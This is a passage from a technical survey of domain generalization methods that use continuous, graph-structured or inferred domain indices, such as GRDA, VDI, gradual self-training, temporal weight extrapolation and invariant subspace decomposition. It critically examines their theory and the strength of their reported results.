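Time runs in one direction, but a spurious feature can change along any line on a map, or outwards from a centre. Suppose examples are spread evenly over a round city of radius 1, and colour agrees with the label with probability $0.9 - 0.4r^2$ at distance $r$ from the centre. By symmetry, the agreement doesn't covary with either coordinate, so CIL with the two coordinates as its target has a penalty of zero. Adding $r^2$ as a third target reveals the drift, but requires knowing where the centre is. Since $r^2$ is uniform between 0 and 1 in a disc, the penalty is then 0.0053, the same as for the steady decline over time.

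Two villages a kilometre apart on opposite sides of a border may differ more in road signs and official language than two cities 500 km apart in the same country. Cai and colleagues assume that the relation between input and label changes smoothly with the index. If the index consists of coordinates, a border violates this assumption.

None of the experiments with continuous indices described so far uses coordinates as the index. Cai and colleagues come closest, but they describe a place by attributes such as climate or land use, so two places count as close if they are similar, however far apart they are on the map. This avoids some of the problems with borders but requires a list of the relevant attributes. They also note that a space of several descriptors has no natural order, so methods that treat domains as a sequence do not extend from time to such spaces.

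Spatial data can also make a test too easy. Suppose a quantity has variance 1, and its values at two places $d$ kilometres apart have correlation $e^{-d/10}$. A rule that looks up the nearest training value and shrinks it by the right factor has a mean squared error of $1 - e^{-d/5}$. If a random split leaves a training sample 1 km from each test sample, the error is 0.18. At a test site 50 km from all training data, it is 1.00, no better than always predicting the average. The rule doesn't use the relation between input and label, but a random split would make it look accurate. Holding out whole blocks of land wider than the range of the correlation avoids this.

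### A graph of neighbouring domains

A graph is a middle option between unordered groups and a numeric index. Each domain is a node, and an edge joins two domains that count as neighbours. A graph can represent a border by leaving out the edge between the places on either side, and it can join the hours of the day in a ring without sine or cosine terms. *Graph-Relational Domain Adaptation* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a method, GRDA, for when the learner has unlabelled data from the target domains.

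GRDA keeps CIDA's three networks but gives the discriminator another task. For each example, the discriminator $D$ turns the features $z$ into a short vector, which has two components in the experiments. For a pair of examples from domains $i$ and $j$, the inner product of their vectors, passed through a sigmoid function $\sigma$, is the predicted probability that the two domains are neighbours. The discriminator learns to match the adjacency matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The encoder learns features that make this prediction fail. According to the lemma of Xu and colleagues, the best discriminator satisfies

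$$\sigma\big(D(z)^\top D(z')\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[A_{ij} \mid z, z'\big],$$

and the encoder reaches its optimum when the right-hand side is the same for every pair of feature values.

How the domains' feature distributions must align depends on the graph. If every domain neighbours every other, all must have the same distribution, as in ordinary domain adaptation. In a star, the central domain's distribution must equal the average of the others, which may differ from each other. In a chain of three, the middle domain's distribution must equal the average of those at the two ends.

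The running example fits the last case because shape and colour agree in 70%, 65% and 60% of pictures in years 0, 1 and 2, so year 1 is exactly the average of its neighbours. GRDA therefore allows the encoding to keep both features together, while marginal invariance does not. For the same reason, GRDA does not force errors when the share of positive labels rises in equal steps over three domains, whereas full alignment would, by the bound of Zhao and colleagues.

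The optimum is less intuitive for longer chains. The theorem implies that a steady rise over four domains, such as a feature present in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of examples, is no longer optimal. A feature present in 60%, 70%, 30% and 40% is optimal, although its largest jump is between two neighbours. If the day is divided into four quarters linked in a ring, the optimum also allows a feature to be present in 90% of examples at night, 10% in the afternoon and 50% in the other two quarters. With 24 hourly domains, a smooth version of that cycle would incur a penalty. The optimum therefore does not always keep neighbours closer than distant domains, and it changes with the number of domains. Full alignment is always optimal too, so the theorem does not determine which solution training finds.

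The lemma also requires probabilities that the discriminator cannot always output. The inner product of a vector with itself is never negative, so the discriminator must give two examples with identical features a probability of at least ½. In the three-domain illustration that Xu and colleagues use to explain the lemma, the formula gives 0.42 and 0.32 in such cases. The proof of a second theorem, on preserving information about the label, repeats the faulty step from CIDA's proof. The worn-out sensor is a counterexample to this theorem too, because two domains joined by an edge must be fully aligned.

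### Temperatures in 48 states

The main real-data test uses monthly average temperatures from 2008 to 2019 in the 48 contiguous US states. The model takes six months as input and predicts the next six. The graph joins adjacent states. One task transfers from the 24 eastern states, which have labels, to the 24 western ones, and the other from the 24 northern states to the 24 southern ones. The table gives mean squared errors by the number of steps on the graph from the nearest labelled state.

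| Target states | Source-only | CDANN | MDD | GRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *East to west* | | | | |
| One step (8 states) | 1.852 | 0.902 | 0.993 | 0.936 |
| Two steps (7) | 1.992 | 2.335 | 1.383 | 1.025 |
| Three or more (9) | 1.942 | 3.002 | 1.603 | 1.830 |
| All 24 | 1.926 | 2.108 | 1.335 | 1.297 |
| *North to south* | | | | |
| One step (10) | 2.255 | 0.924 | 1.159 | 0.754 |
| Two steps (6) | 1.900 | 6.434 | 2.087 | 0.882 |
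| Three or more (8) | 3.032 | 1.882 | 3.149 | 1.889 |
| All 24 | 2.426 | 2.621 | 2.054 | 1.165 |

GRDA has the lowest average error in both tasks. Its lead in the east-to-west task is 3%, which could be due to chance, as there are no standard deviations. In the north-to-south task, its error is 43% below that of the next best method. Its advantage is clearest two steps away in the graph. Three or more steps away, another method does better in both tasks, though only barely from north to south. Reporting errors by graph distance is a useful safeguard against the problem with random splits, but the comparison leaves out CIDA with latitude and longitude as its index, so it does not show whether a graph works better than two coordinates.

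The size of the errors is also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues normalize the input data by their mean and variance. If they scaled the target temperatures the same way, an error above 1 would be roughly as bad as always predicting the average, or worse.

GRDA's largest gains are on synthetic data. On one set with 60 domains, it reaches 96.8%, against 66.2% for the best baseline. In those data, the same angle determines both a domain's class boundary and its chance of an edge to another domain, so the graph is informative by construction. On photographs of cars, with the graph defined by viewpoint and year of manufacture, GRDA reaches 51.0% and DANN 50.2%. With a stronger network, MDD and GRDA both reach 56.6%.

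### Inferring the index

When nobody recorded an index, one can try to infer it from the data. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Indexing Variational Bayes*, begin by defining what they are looking for. They use two indices, a global index $t$ with one value for each domain and a local index $a$ with one value for each example. With $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, they call $t$ and $a$ domain indices if there are features $z$ such that

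$$(t, a) = \arg\max\ I(x;\, a, t, z) + I(y; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(t; z) = 0.$$

The features must be independent of the global index and as informative as possible about the label. Together with the indices, they must also retain as much of the input as possible. Independence from the global index is marginal invariance, so the method has the same weaknesses as other methods that require it.

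The method, variational domain indexing (VDI), starts from data that are already sorted into domains and infers the indices in several steps:

1. A network maps each input to a local index of four or eight numbers, from which a second network must be able to reconstruct the input.
2. For every pair of domains, VDI computes the earth mover's distance between their sets of local indices. This is the least average distance over which one must move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
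3. Multidimensional scaling places the domains as points in a plane so that their distances match the computed ones as well as possible.
4. Another network turns each point into a probability distribution over the domain's global index.

The encoder receives the input and both indices. The discriminator predicts the domain rather than $t$ from the features. Since $t$ is fixed for each domain, features that contain no information about the domain also contain none about $t$.

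Xu and colleagues found that averaging the local indices, though simpler than steps 2 and 3, fails. In their synthetic data, each domain's local indices form one cluster per class. The domains differ in how far apart these clusters are, but have nearly the same average index.

VDI also assumes that all global indices come from a single Gaussian distribution. In *Bayesian Domain Adaptation with Gaussian Mixture Domain-Indexing*, Ling, Li and colleagues argue that this assumption overlooks the structure among domains, and they use a mixture of Gaussians instead.

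### Inferred values against true ones

Xu and colleagues check the inferred indices wherever they know the true ones. On Circle, the toy problem with 30 domains from the CIDA experiments, the inferred index, reduced to one dimension, has a correlation of 0.97 with the true one. On the two synthetic graph datasets, they link domains whose inferred indices are close and compare the resulting graph with the true one. The area under the curve, the probability that a random pair of neighbours has closer inferred indices than a random pair of non-neighbours, is 0.83 with 15 domains and 0.91 with 60. The true graph is drawn at random based on the angles of the domains. If the angles are spread evenly, ranking pairs by the difference between their true angles gives an expected value of $\tfrac12 + 4/\pi^2 \approx 0.91$, so the result for 60 domains is about as good as possible.

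The evidence from real data is weaker. For the US states, Xu and colleagues plot the inferred indices, colour them by latitude and longitude, and describe them as highly correlated with both, but give no coefficient. States with similar latitudes or longitudes lie near each other. In the car photographs, front and rear views end up close together although they are 180 degrees apart, which makes sense if the indices reflect similarity of appearance.

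VDI improves predictions in most of the tests. On Circle it reaches 94.3%, against 60.1% for the best baseline. For temperatures, with labels from six western states, its average error over the other 42 is 2.50, against 4.58 without adaptation. But in the four states nearest to the labelled ones, it raises the error from 1.18 to 2.16. On the car data, it beats the best baseline by 1.1 points. The comparison omits CIDA and GRDA because they need an index that isn't available in this setting, so any loss in accuracy from inferring an index instead of recording it remains unmeasured. Errors from the GRDA and VDI temperature experiments can't be compared directly to measure it, because the north-to-south error without adaptation is 2.43 in the GRDA experiments and 4.56 in the VDI experiments.

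### Limits of an inferred index

The definition also admits useless indices, and Xu and colleagues construct one for a proof in an appendix. The features are a copy of the input, and the index is any variable unrelated to the data, such as a constant. The features are then independent of the index and retain all the information, so both terms reach their maximum.

VDI's training objective rules out this particular solution when inputs differ between domains, since the features must then carry no information about the domain. The local index may still carry it, though. In the three synthetic datasets, the input has two dimensions and the local index four, so the local index can store the whole input. A constant global index then does not worsen the mutual-information terms of the theorem that guarantees an optimal index. VDI's construction leads it to a useful index, in particular through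 the distances between domains and the requirement that the global index help to reconstruct the local ones.

Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible relabeling of the index values. The definition therefore doesn't fix the distances between domains or their order, even though distance is the reason to prefer an index over group labels. VDI's distances come from the earth mover's distance and depend on what the network for the local index encodes. Multidimensional scaling determines positions only up to rotation and reflection, so an inferred index has no unit and no direction. It can place two years close together without showing which came first.

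In the running example, an ideal method of this kind would recover the order of the years. The rate at which shape and colour agree falls by 5 percentage points a year, so the distance between two years is proportional to the time between them. But without labels from year 8, the method still cannot determine whether colour or shape has become unreliable. If colour's reliability followed the seasons instead, a spring day and an autumn day with the same reliability would get the same index, which may be right for adaptation but would not identify the date.

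VDI needs to know which examples belong to the same domain, which Xu and colleagues name as a limitation. If each example has its own timestamp, the examples must first be grouped into bins, and small bins make the distances noisy. In the running example, two samples of 50 pictures from the same year would differ in agreement rate by about 7.6 percentage points on average, more than the true difference of 5 points between one year and the next.

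## Ignoring the index or following it

Invariance methods assume that some informative features keep the same relation to the label at every index value, so the trained model can ignore the index. The opposite approach is to learn how the best predictor changes with $t$ and extrapolate to the next value. This assumes that the relation between features and label changes smoothly enough to predict its next step from its past.

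### Betting on a drifting colour

In the steady decline example, colour agrees with the label at rate $0.9 - 0.4t$ over training times 0 to 1, and shape agrees 75% of the time throughout. Extrapolating to $t=1.5$ gives colour a rate of 30%, so a method that follows the index reads colour in reverse. If the trend holds, this method is right 70% of the time, compared with 75% for a rule that uses shape. If colour has instead recovered to 90%, the reversed rule is right only 10% of the time, and the shape rule is still right 75% of the time.

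The follower has more to gain at later times. If the linear trend continues, reversed colour overtakes shape at $t=1.625$ and reaches 90% at $t=2$, a gain of 15 points over shape. If colour has recovered by then, the follower loses 65 points, so following the trend is worth the risk only for a learner at least 81% sure that it will continue.

A follower can also keep shape. For a linear score $av+bs$ and squared error, the best weights at any time depend on $m = 2p_s - 1$:

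$$a = \frac{2-2m^2}{4-m^2}, \qquad b = \frac{3m}{4-m^2}.$$

The value of $m$ falls from 0.8 at $t=0$ to 0 at $t=1$, and extending the line to $t=1.5$ gives $-0.4$. The table gives the squared-error risk at $t=1.5$ in both scenarios.

| Predictor | Colour at 30% | Colour back at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit, $0.44v + 0.31s$ | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| Shape only, $0.5v$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Extrapolated, $0.44v - 0.31s$ | 0.66 | 1.24 |

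All three rules give shape more weight than colour, so they all classify by shape, with 75% accuracy in every cell, and differ only in confidence. Shape alone is the best fit at $t=1$, when colour carries no information, so a learner that kept its latest model would do as well as an invariant one. The extrapolated rule has a lower expected risk than shape alone only if the probability that the line continues is above 84%.

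A learner unsure which scenario will occur minimises its expected risk by using the best weights for the expected value of $m$, because the risk is linear in $m$. If the line continues with probability 2/3 and colour recovers otherwise, that expected value is zero, so the best forecast gives colour no weight. Ignoring colour is also the cautious choice, because any weight on it raises the worst-case risk if colour could end up on either side of 50%.

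### A label rule that turns with time

In other problems, no useful feature has a stable relationship with the label. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a disc, and the label is positive on one side of a line through the centre. The line turns by 18 degrees per period, and the learner has labelled data from 15 periods. In periods 0 and 10 the line is the same but the labels are opposite. If a feature satisfied conditional invariance, the probability of a positive label given that feature would be the same in both periods, so it would have to be ½ and the feature would be useless for prediction.

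A classifier whose line is off by $\delta$ degrees misclassifies a share $\delta/180$ of the points. If the turning continues at 18 degrees per period, the latest model is therefore wrong on 10% of points one period after training and 50% five periods after, while a follower that has learned the 18-degree step makes no errors. If the turning stops when training ends, the two models' error rates are swapped.

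The inputs in this example stay the same across the index, so the rotation shows up only in the labels. Rotated images are easier to handle because an encoder that receives the index, like CIDA's, can rotate them back.

### Gradual adaptation with unlabelled data

When the inputs do move, a classifier can follow them without new labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyse a procedure that starts from a classifier trained on labelled source data and updates it one period at a time. The current classifier labels the next period's examples, and a new classifier trains on these pseudo-labels. In the notation of a later analysis, *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), the step is

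$$h_t = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{x \in S_t} \ell\big(f(x),\, h_{t-1}(x)\big),$$

where $S_t$ is the unlabelled sample from period $t$. After a small shift, the old classifier still labels most examples correctly, so the new one moves with the data. After a large shift, most pseudo-labels can be wrong, and self-training directly on the target then reinforces the mistakes.

Kumar and colleagues test this on portraits of American high-school seniors, where the task is to predict gender. The first 2,000 pictures (1905 to 1935) have labels, the next 14,000 are unlabelled intermediate data, and the target is the 2,000 after that (1969 to 1973). The source classifier is 98% accurate on pictures from its own years and 75% accurate on the target. Self-training directly on the target raises target accuracy to 77%, and self-training through the intermediate years raises it to 84%.

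Their theory assumes that in every period some linear classifier separates most of the data with a margin $1/R$, and that the share of positive labels stays constant. Between periods, no point in either class may move farther than $\rho$, which must be smaller than the margin. Each step can then multiply the loss by up to

$$\beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R},$$

besides adding a sampling error. The bound after $T$ steps contains $\beta^{T+1}$, which for ten steps is at least 2,048. It therefore says something only if the initial loss is below about 0.05%. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

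The classifier also needs regularization, a limit on the size of its weights, however much data there is. Its predictions already match all its own pseudo-labels, so without this limit it can reduce the loss by scaling up its weights instead of moving its boundary. Without regularization, accuracy falls from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on rotated digits.

Gradual self-training does not help in the colour example, although the drift is gradual. At $t=0$ the best classifier follows colour, so the pseudo-labels are the colours, and every later classifier learns colour again. The final classifier, at $t=1.5$, has 30% accuracy. The theory excludes this case because a growing share of each class jumps from one colour to the other, a distance of 2 in the feature's units, and no picture changes colour by a small amount. Kumar and colleagues find a similar failure when they build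 intermediate domains by mixing in more and more target images.

On the disc, self-training reproduces the old line in every period. It would not do so if an empty strip separated the classes, because the strip would turn with the rule and be visible in the unlabelled inputs. Under the margin assumption, such a strip exists.

### Predicting the next model

In temporal domain generalization, the learner has labelled data from past periods but none from the future. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes discrete and continuous versions of the problem. In the discrete version, the periods are evenly spaced and the learner predicts for the next one. In the continuous version, the gaps vary and the learner must produce model parameters $\theta(t_s)$ for any later time $t_s$.

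Gradient interpolation (Nasery and colleagues, 2021) trains a network that takes time as an input, with a loss that involves how its output changes over time. DRAIN (2023) uses a recurrent network to generate the predictor's weights from one period to the next. Koodos (2024) uses a neural network to learn a differential equation for the weights, so it can produce weights for any date. When Cai and colleagues trained on 28 years of yearbook portraits and tested on 12 later years, Koodos had an error of 6.6% and DRAIN 10.5%, against 8.6% for ERM, which ignores the year. The standard deviations are about one point, so Koodos's lead over ERM is modest, and DRAIN did worse than ERM even though it uses the year.

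The simplest way to follow is to continue the change in the weights. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, do this with the last two models:

$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

In the colour example, extrapolating from the best weights at $t=0.5$ and $t=1$ gives $0.56v - 0.31s$ at $t=1.5$. If the linear trend continues, the risk is 0.67, almost as low as the best possible 0.66. On the disc, the rule works one period ahead, turning the dividing line by 16 degrees instead of 18. Five periods ahead, it turns the line by only 51 degrees instead of 90 and misclassifies 22% of points, because the best weights move along a circle while the formula extrapolates in a straight line.

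The difference between two deep networks' weights may mean little, because networks with different weights can compute the same function, such as when two hidden units swap places. Separate training runs produce such variants at random, so Madaan and colleagues start each period's training from the previous period's weights. This keeps successive models close together and clearly improves results.

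Even so, no method they tried was consistently better than the latest model. They tested averages of past models, the formula above, IRM and group DRO, among other methods, on news language modelling, news summarization and four classification tasks with dated examples. For news summarization they also chose $\alpha$ using future data, to find the best possible step. The best $\alpha$ fluctuated over time and was often below one or even negative, which means that a step backwards would have been better. Shrinking the latest weights towards zero helped on the news tasks but not on the other four.

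Their study leaves out DRAIN and Koodos because predicting every weight of a large network is too computationally demanding. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) addresses this problem with LoTiC, which freezes a large network and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, in which only a compact core changes with time. LoTiC was tested on two interlocking crescents that rotate by 18 degrees per domain, with 15 domains for training and 5 for testing. It reaches more than 97% accuracy with base networks of up to 8 billion parameters. A version of Koodos that evolves the whole adapter fits the observed domains equally well and is still accurate one step ahead, but falls behind LoTiC after that, so a good fit to past domains does not show which model will extrapolate well.

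### Moving a model through a space of descriptors

Cai and colleagues extend the idea of smooth change from time to a vector $t$ of several descriptors. Their method, NeuralLTO, gives every training domain its own parameter vector, compresses it to a code $e(t)$ of 32 numbers, and learns to carry the code from one domain to another:

$$e(t_j) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{d} \exp\big((t_j^k - t_i^k)\,V^k(t_i)\big)\right) e(t_i).$$

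Here $d$ is the number of descriptors, $V^k$ is a matrix that a neural network computes from the starting point, and $\exp$ is the matrix exponential. For an unseen domain, the method takes the code of the nearest training domain, transports it and decodes the result into a full set of weights.

This form comes from Lie groups, which are families of smoothly varying transformations that can be combined and undone. Rotations are the standard example. On the disc, the vector perpendicular to the dividing line rotates by 18 degrees per period, and a single constant matrix $V$ reproduces this exactly for any number of periods ahead.

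Cai and colleagues require the transport to change nothing when the descriptors stay the same, to be reversible, and to give the same result whether it moves between two domains directly or through a third. The formula guarantees the first property and an invertible matrix for each move. It does not guarantee the third property, because $V^k$ depends on the starting point and matrix exponentials do not generally commute, so training has to produce it approximately.

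In the experiments on scaled and rotated crescents, removing the exponential raises the error from 3.2% to 34.8%, about the same as ERM. Replacing the whole operator with an ordinary network raises it to 13.3%. On satellite images, the same two changes raise the error from 35.9% to 37.8% and 42.1% respectively, so the structure matters less where nothing is literally rotating.

Cai and colleagues' theorem that the best parameters form a smooth surface assumes that the conditional distribution fixes the parameters uniquely. Networks with interchangeable hidden units violate this assumption, as Madaan and colleagues' account of weight variants implies. The method may avoid the problem in practice because it trains all the domains' parameters together with the operator. Cai and colleagues' experiments also mostly test interpolation, since they draw the test domains at random from the same collection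 as the training domains in every dataset except the yearbook portraits.

### Separating a stable part from a moving part

A model can also ignore the index in one part and follow it in another. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, work this out for a linear relation $y_t = x_t^\top\gamma_t + \varepsilon_t$ whose weights $\gamma_t$ change over time. The procedure has four steps:

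1. Estimate the covariance of the inputs and the regression weights in many time windows.
2. Find a rotation of the inputs that splits them into groups of directions, uncorrelated with each other in every window.
3. Keep the groups along which the weights stay constant. Together they form the invariant subspace, and the other groups form the residual subspace.
4. Estimate the constant weights $\beta^{\text{inv}}$ from the whole history and a correction $\delta_t$ in the residual subspace from a short recent window. The prediction uses $\beta^{\text{inv}} + \delta_t$, or $\beta^{\text{inv}}$ alone if there are no recent labels.

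In Lazzaretto and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the weight along one direction is always 2. Along the other it falls from 3 to 1 during training, and later varies between 1 and $-1.5$. Using a fixed weight $b$ in a direction where the true weight is $\gamma$ changes the explained variance in proportion to $2b\gamma - b^2$, so a positive $b$ increases it only if $\gamma > b/2$. A pooled regression gives the second direction a weight of about 2, which reduces the explained variance once the true weight drops below 1, while a weight of zero never reduces it. They prove that $\beta^{\text{inv}}$ is the best choice in the worst case if the weights can change arbitrarily in the residual subspace but stay fixed in the other subspace.

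The split also makes following cheaper. With $p$ inputs, $m$ recent observations and $n$ historical ones, a regression on recent data has an error of about $p/m$ times the noise variance. The split reduces this to about

$$\frac{\dim(\mathcal S^{\text{inv}})}{n} + \frac{\dim(\mathcal S^{\text{res}})}{m},$$

up to constants. With ten inputs, seven invariant directions, 6,000 historical observations and 15 recent ones, that is about 0.20 instead of 0.67. The theorem assumes that the subspaces are known. Estimating them takes thousands of observations, and Lazzaretto and colleagues name this step as the method's main limitation.

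The method would miss shape, the stable feature in the digit example. The sum and difference of shape and colour are uncorrelated with each other at all times. The best weights along these two directions are proportional to $(1+2m)/(2+m)$ and $(1-2m)/(2-m)$, and both change as colour drifts. The invariant subspace is therefore empty, although shape with a weight of 0.5 meets Lazzaretto and colleagues' definition of a time-invariant parameter. Their result on optimality among all time-invariant parameters needs an extra condition, which this example violates.

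Their real-data test uses a tunnel in which a sensor measures light from a main source and two small LEDs. The main light passes through two polarizers, whose angle changes over time and determines how much of it reaches the sensor, while the LED light bypasses them. Ordinary regression, trained on 7,000 readings and tested on the next 1,000 without adaptation, explains 56% of the variance in training but has an $R^2$ of $-10.7$ in the test. The invariant part explains only 2% in training and 6% in the test, but it is the only predictor with a positive test score. It depends almost entirely on the LEDs. The main light produces most of the variation, so a predictor that works at every angle can explain little of it.

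He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*, apply a similar division to deep networks. Their example is a traffic camera whose pictures contain cars mostly by day, so a model that follows the drift can still learn to detect daylight instead of cars. Their method, SYNC, is based on the assumption that a picture reflects both static and changing factors, and that some of each kind cause the label while others are only spuriously correlated with it. A further drift factor changes how the causes determine the label. Recurrent networks learn how the changing factors evolve, so the model can project them into later periods.

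To separate causal features from spurious ones, SYNC rewards static features that are alike in pictures of the same class from consecutive periods and different between classes. It then rewards changing features that resemble the static causal ones within a class. But a strong spurious feature can also meet the static criterion. In the original running example, two same-class pictures from nearly the same date have the same colour 69% of the time, on average over the training years, and the same shape 62.5% of the time, so colour would score higher on the criterion.

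The proposition behind the criterion also has a gap. Its argument is that less uncertainty remains about the causal feature than about a spurious one once their earlier values are known, so the causal feature must share more information with its earlier values. But shared information is total uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty, so the inference can fail when the spurious feature has more uncertainty to begin with.

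He and colleagues compare SYNC with 20 other methods on seven datasets, testing on the last third of the periods. The table shows accuracies in per cent. The first column averages three datasets with artificial drift (two synthetic problems and rotated digits), and the second averages four datasets collected over time (school portraits, traffic-camera pictures, electricity supply and online news). The last column gives the accuracy in the worst test period, averaged over all seven datasets. SDE-EDG also follows the index, modelling trajectories of features with stochastic differential equations.

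| Method | Artificial drift | Recorded data | Worst period, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.2 | 72.8 | 51.9 |
| IRM | 51.2 | 70.3 | 52.7 |
| Gradient interpolation | 54.7 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| DRAIN | 55.3 | 72.6 | 54.8 |
| SDE-EDG | 68.8 | 74.3 | 55.4 |
| SYNC | 70.5 | 75.1 | 63.4 |

SYNC leads ERM by 18 points under artificial drift and by about 2 points on recorded data. IRM, which ignores the period, is slightly worse than ERM on both. In the worst period, earlier methods that follow the index do little better than methods built to ignore the domain, the best of which reach 56%. He and colleagues suggest that a method that follows the index deteriorates over longer spans if it has learned the wrong pattern, while stable features limit how far performance falls. In their ablation on rotated digits, adding only the static criterion helps more in the worst period (44.1% against 42.9%),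 and adding only the changing criterion helps more on average (49.2% against 48.7%). These differences are small, and the results have no standard deviations.

### What the training data can tell

A learner can check whether it can ignore the index by looking for informative features that pass a test of conditional invariance. Shape passes in the colour example, but no useful feature passes on the disc. Lazzaretto and colleagues run the corresponding check for linear models. In each window, they correlate a candidate subspace's predictions with the prediction errors, and they keep the subspace if the average absolute correlation stays below a threshold.

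*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a cruder measure, the change in the rank correlation between a feature and the label from one context to another. Larger changes went with worse transfer. In its test of transfer over time, one performance score fell from 0.36 to $-0.15$ and another from 0.44 to 0.01, and adding information about the context left both the same to three decimals. The scores in the other settings didn't change either, so the added information probably had no influence on the model, and the test gives little evidence about whether following the index would have worked.

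One can also test whether following the index would have helped in the past by training on the earlier dates, predicting the later training dates, and comparing an extrapolated model with the latest model and an invariant one. Madaan and colleagues choose $\alpha$ this way, using the step that would have worked best from the previous period to the current one. If the best step keeps changing sign, there is no trend to follow. The test should cover predictions as far ahead as the model will have to make, because the Koodos adapter was accurate one step ahead and worse later.

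These checks separate the two examples, but they cannot show what happens after the last training date. In the colour example, a follower trained up to $t=0.5$ correctly predicts that colour's reliability will be 60% at $t=0.75$, and its risk is 0.73, compared with 0.75 for shape. The check favours following whether or not colour starts to recover at $t=1$. Any learning method outputs the same predictor in both cases, because the training data are the same.

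The invariant rule is no more certain to hold at unobserved times, so Lazzaretto and colleagues explicitly assume that the invariant subspace remains invariant then. Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on identifying reasonable assumptions about how the data change than on new algorithms.

Such assumptions have to come from knowledge of the process. In the light tunnel, the LEDs' light never passes through the polarizers, so there is reason to expect its effect on the sensor to stay the same. But a person sets the polarizer angle, so its next value cannot be predicted from past readings.

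## How strong the evidence on real data is

Lin and colleagues test CIL on five real datasets, four in the main text and one in an appendix. Each task has two classes and a numeric index, and the test data come from a range of index values held out of training. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for ERM, for the strongest competitor in the published tables and for CIL, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. For the portraits, it gives the accuracy in the worst test period.

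| Task | Index | Training | Test | ERM | Best competitor | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price above the year's average | year built | 1900–1950 | 1951–2000 | 73.94 (5.04) | ZIN: 77.54 (0.30) | 79.29 (0.77) |
| Fraudulent insurance claim | customer's age | 19–49 | 50–64 | 72.84 (1.44) | HRM: 73.52 (0.46) | 75.01 (1.18) |
| Server's CPU use above 13% | minute of the day | rest of the day | 10:00–15:00 | 57.38 (0.64) | IRMv1, hourly bins: 66.49 (0.10) | 71.29 (0.04) |
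| Gender from yearbook portrait | year | 1930–1970 | 1970–2013 | 63.09 | Fine-tuning: 69.62 | 71.22 |
| Heart disease | cholesterol | 60–220 | 220–421 | 80.58 (2.10) | IRMv1: 83.17 (1.65) | 84.79 (0.92) |

CIL comes first on all five. It beats the best competitor by 4.8 points on the server data and by 1.5 to 1.8 points on the others. The October 2023 preprint showed a larger lead on house prices, 3.9 points, because its table did not yet include ZIN and HRM, two methods that infer groups from the data. The published text still gives the lead on house prices as over 5 points, but that is the lead over ERM.

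The standard deviations measure how much the accuracy varies between training runs. Judged by that variation, the leads on house prices and insurance are about 4.7 and 2.6 standard errors. But all runs share one test set, so the standard deviations leave out the uncertainty from sampling that set. Lin and colleagues do not give the number of test houses. If there were 1,000, and two models disagreed on 15% of them, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 1.2 points from sampling alone. A lead of 1.75 points would then be weak evidence, even if accuracy varied little between runs.

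### Does binning do the damage?

The case for CIL rests partly on the claim that existing methods fail on a continuous index whether or not it is binned. The main table in Lin and colleagues' paper includes "discrete" and "continuous" versions of IRMv1 and REx, which should test this claim. But for house prices and insurance, the continuous rows are identical to the 50-bin rows in an appendix table that varies the number of bins. The appendix table gives these test accuracies.

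| Bins | IRMv1, houses | REx, houses | IRMv1, insurance | REx, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.68 | 70.97 | 71.52 | 74.43 |
| 5 | 73.46 | 71.30 | 68.41 | 74.42 |
| 10 | 72.97 | 70.46 | 67.28 | 73.20 |
| 25 | 74.42 | 71.01 | 54.25 | 72.96 |
| 50 | 75.40 | 68.82 | 52.09 | 72.90 |

On insurance, IRMv1's accuracy falls steadily as the bins shrink, by 19 points in all, as the noise argument predicts. On house prices it does the opposite and is best with 50 bins, about one per year of construction, where each bin holds the fewest houses. REx loses 1.5 to 2 points between the coarsest and the finest split, about the size of the larger standard deviations in the table.

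On the server data, each hourly bin holds 1,800 records. If the continuous version uses one domain per minute, each domain holds 30. IRMv1 still scores 66.20% in the continuous version and 66.49% with hourly bins. REx drops from 65.86% to 63.95%.

Only one of the six comparisons between coarse and fine domains shows a collapse. Small domains can ruin an invariance penalty on real data, but they don't do so reliably, and the coloured MNIST experiment with 1,024 domains makes the problem look more common than it is.

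IRMv1's gain on house prices may not come from invariance either. With very few examples per domain, the IRMv1 penalty mostly discourages confident outputs, regardless of how the index is ordered. This could help on a small dataset, as any regularizer can. Shuffling the years among the houses and retraining would test this. If the accuracy stayed at 75%, the year would have contributed nothing.

The choice of bins also affects CIL's lead. For insurance, the main table uses the ten-bin results for IRMv1 and REx, although the text describes five-year bins, which would give six bins. With two or five bins, REx reaches 74.4%, and CIL's lead shrinks from 1.5 points over HRM to 0.6 over REx, less than one standard error. The appendix table doesn't allow a comparison of CIL across datasets, because its CIL row repeats the results from the synthetic logit data.

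The other half of the claim is that a method gains more by using the index as a number than by using it to form groups. The server data support this best. On them, IRMv1 with hourly groups gains 9.1 points over ERM and CIL gains 13.9, so the groups already deliver about two thirds of the improvement.

### Settings that fit the test hours

The 4.8-point lead on the server data depends on a setting. The regressors $h$ and $g$ are small networks, and Lin and colleagues report what happens when their hidden layers change in size:

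| Hidden units | Accuracy, 10:00–15:00 | Accuracy, training hours |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 71.3 (0.04) | 81.3 (1.7) |
| 64 | 70.4 (1.2) | 84.2 (2.6) |
| 512 | 68.8 (1.6) | 85.3 (2.3) |
| 256 | 68.1 (2.3) | 85.6 (2.7) |
| 32 | 64.2 (5.5) | 84.4 (6.0) |

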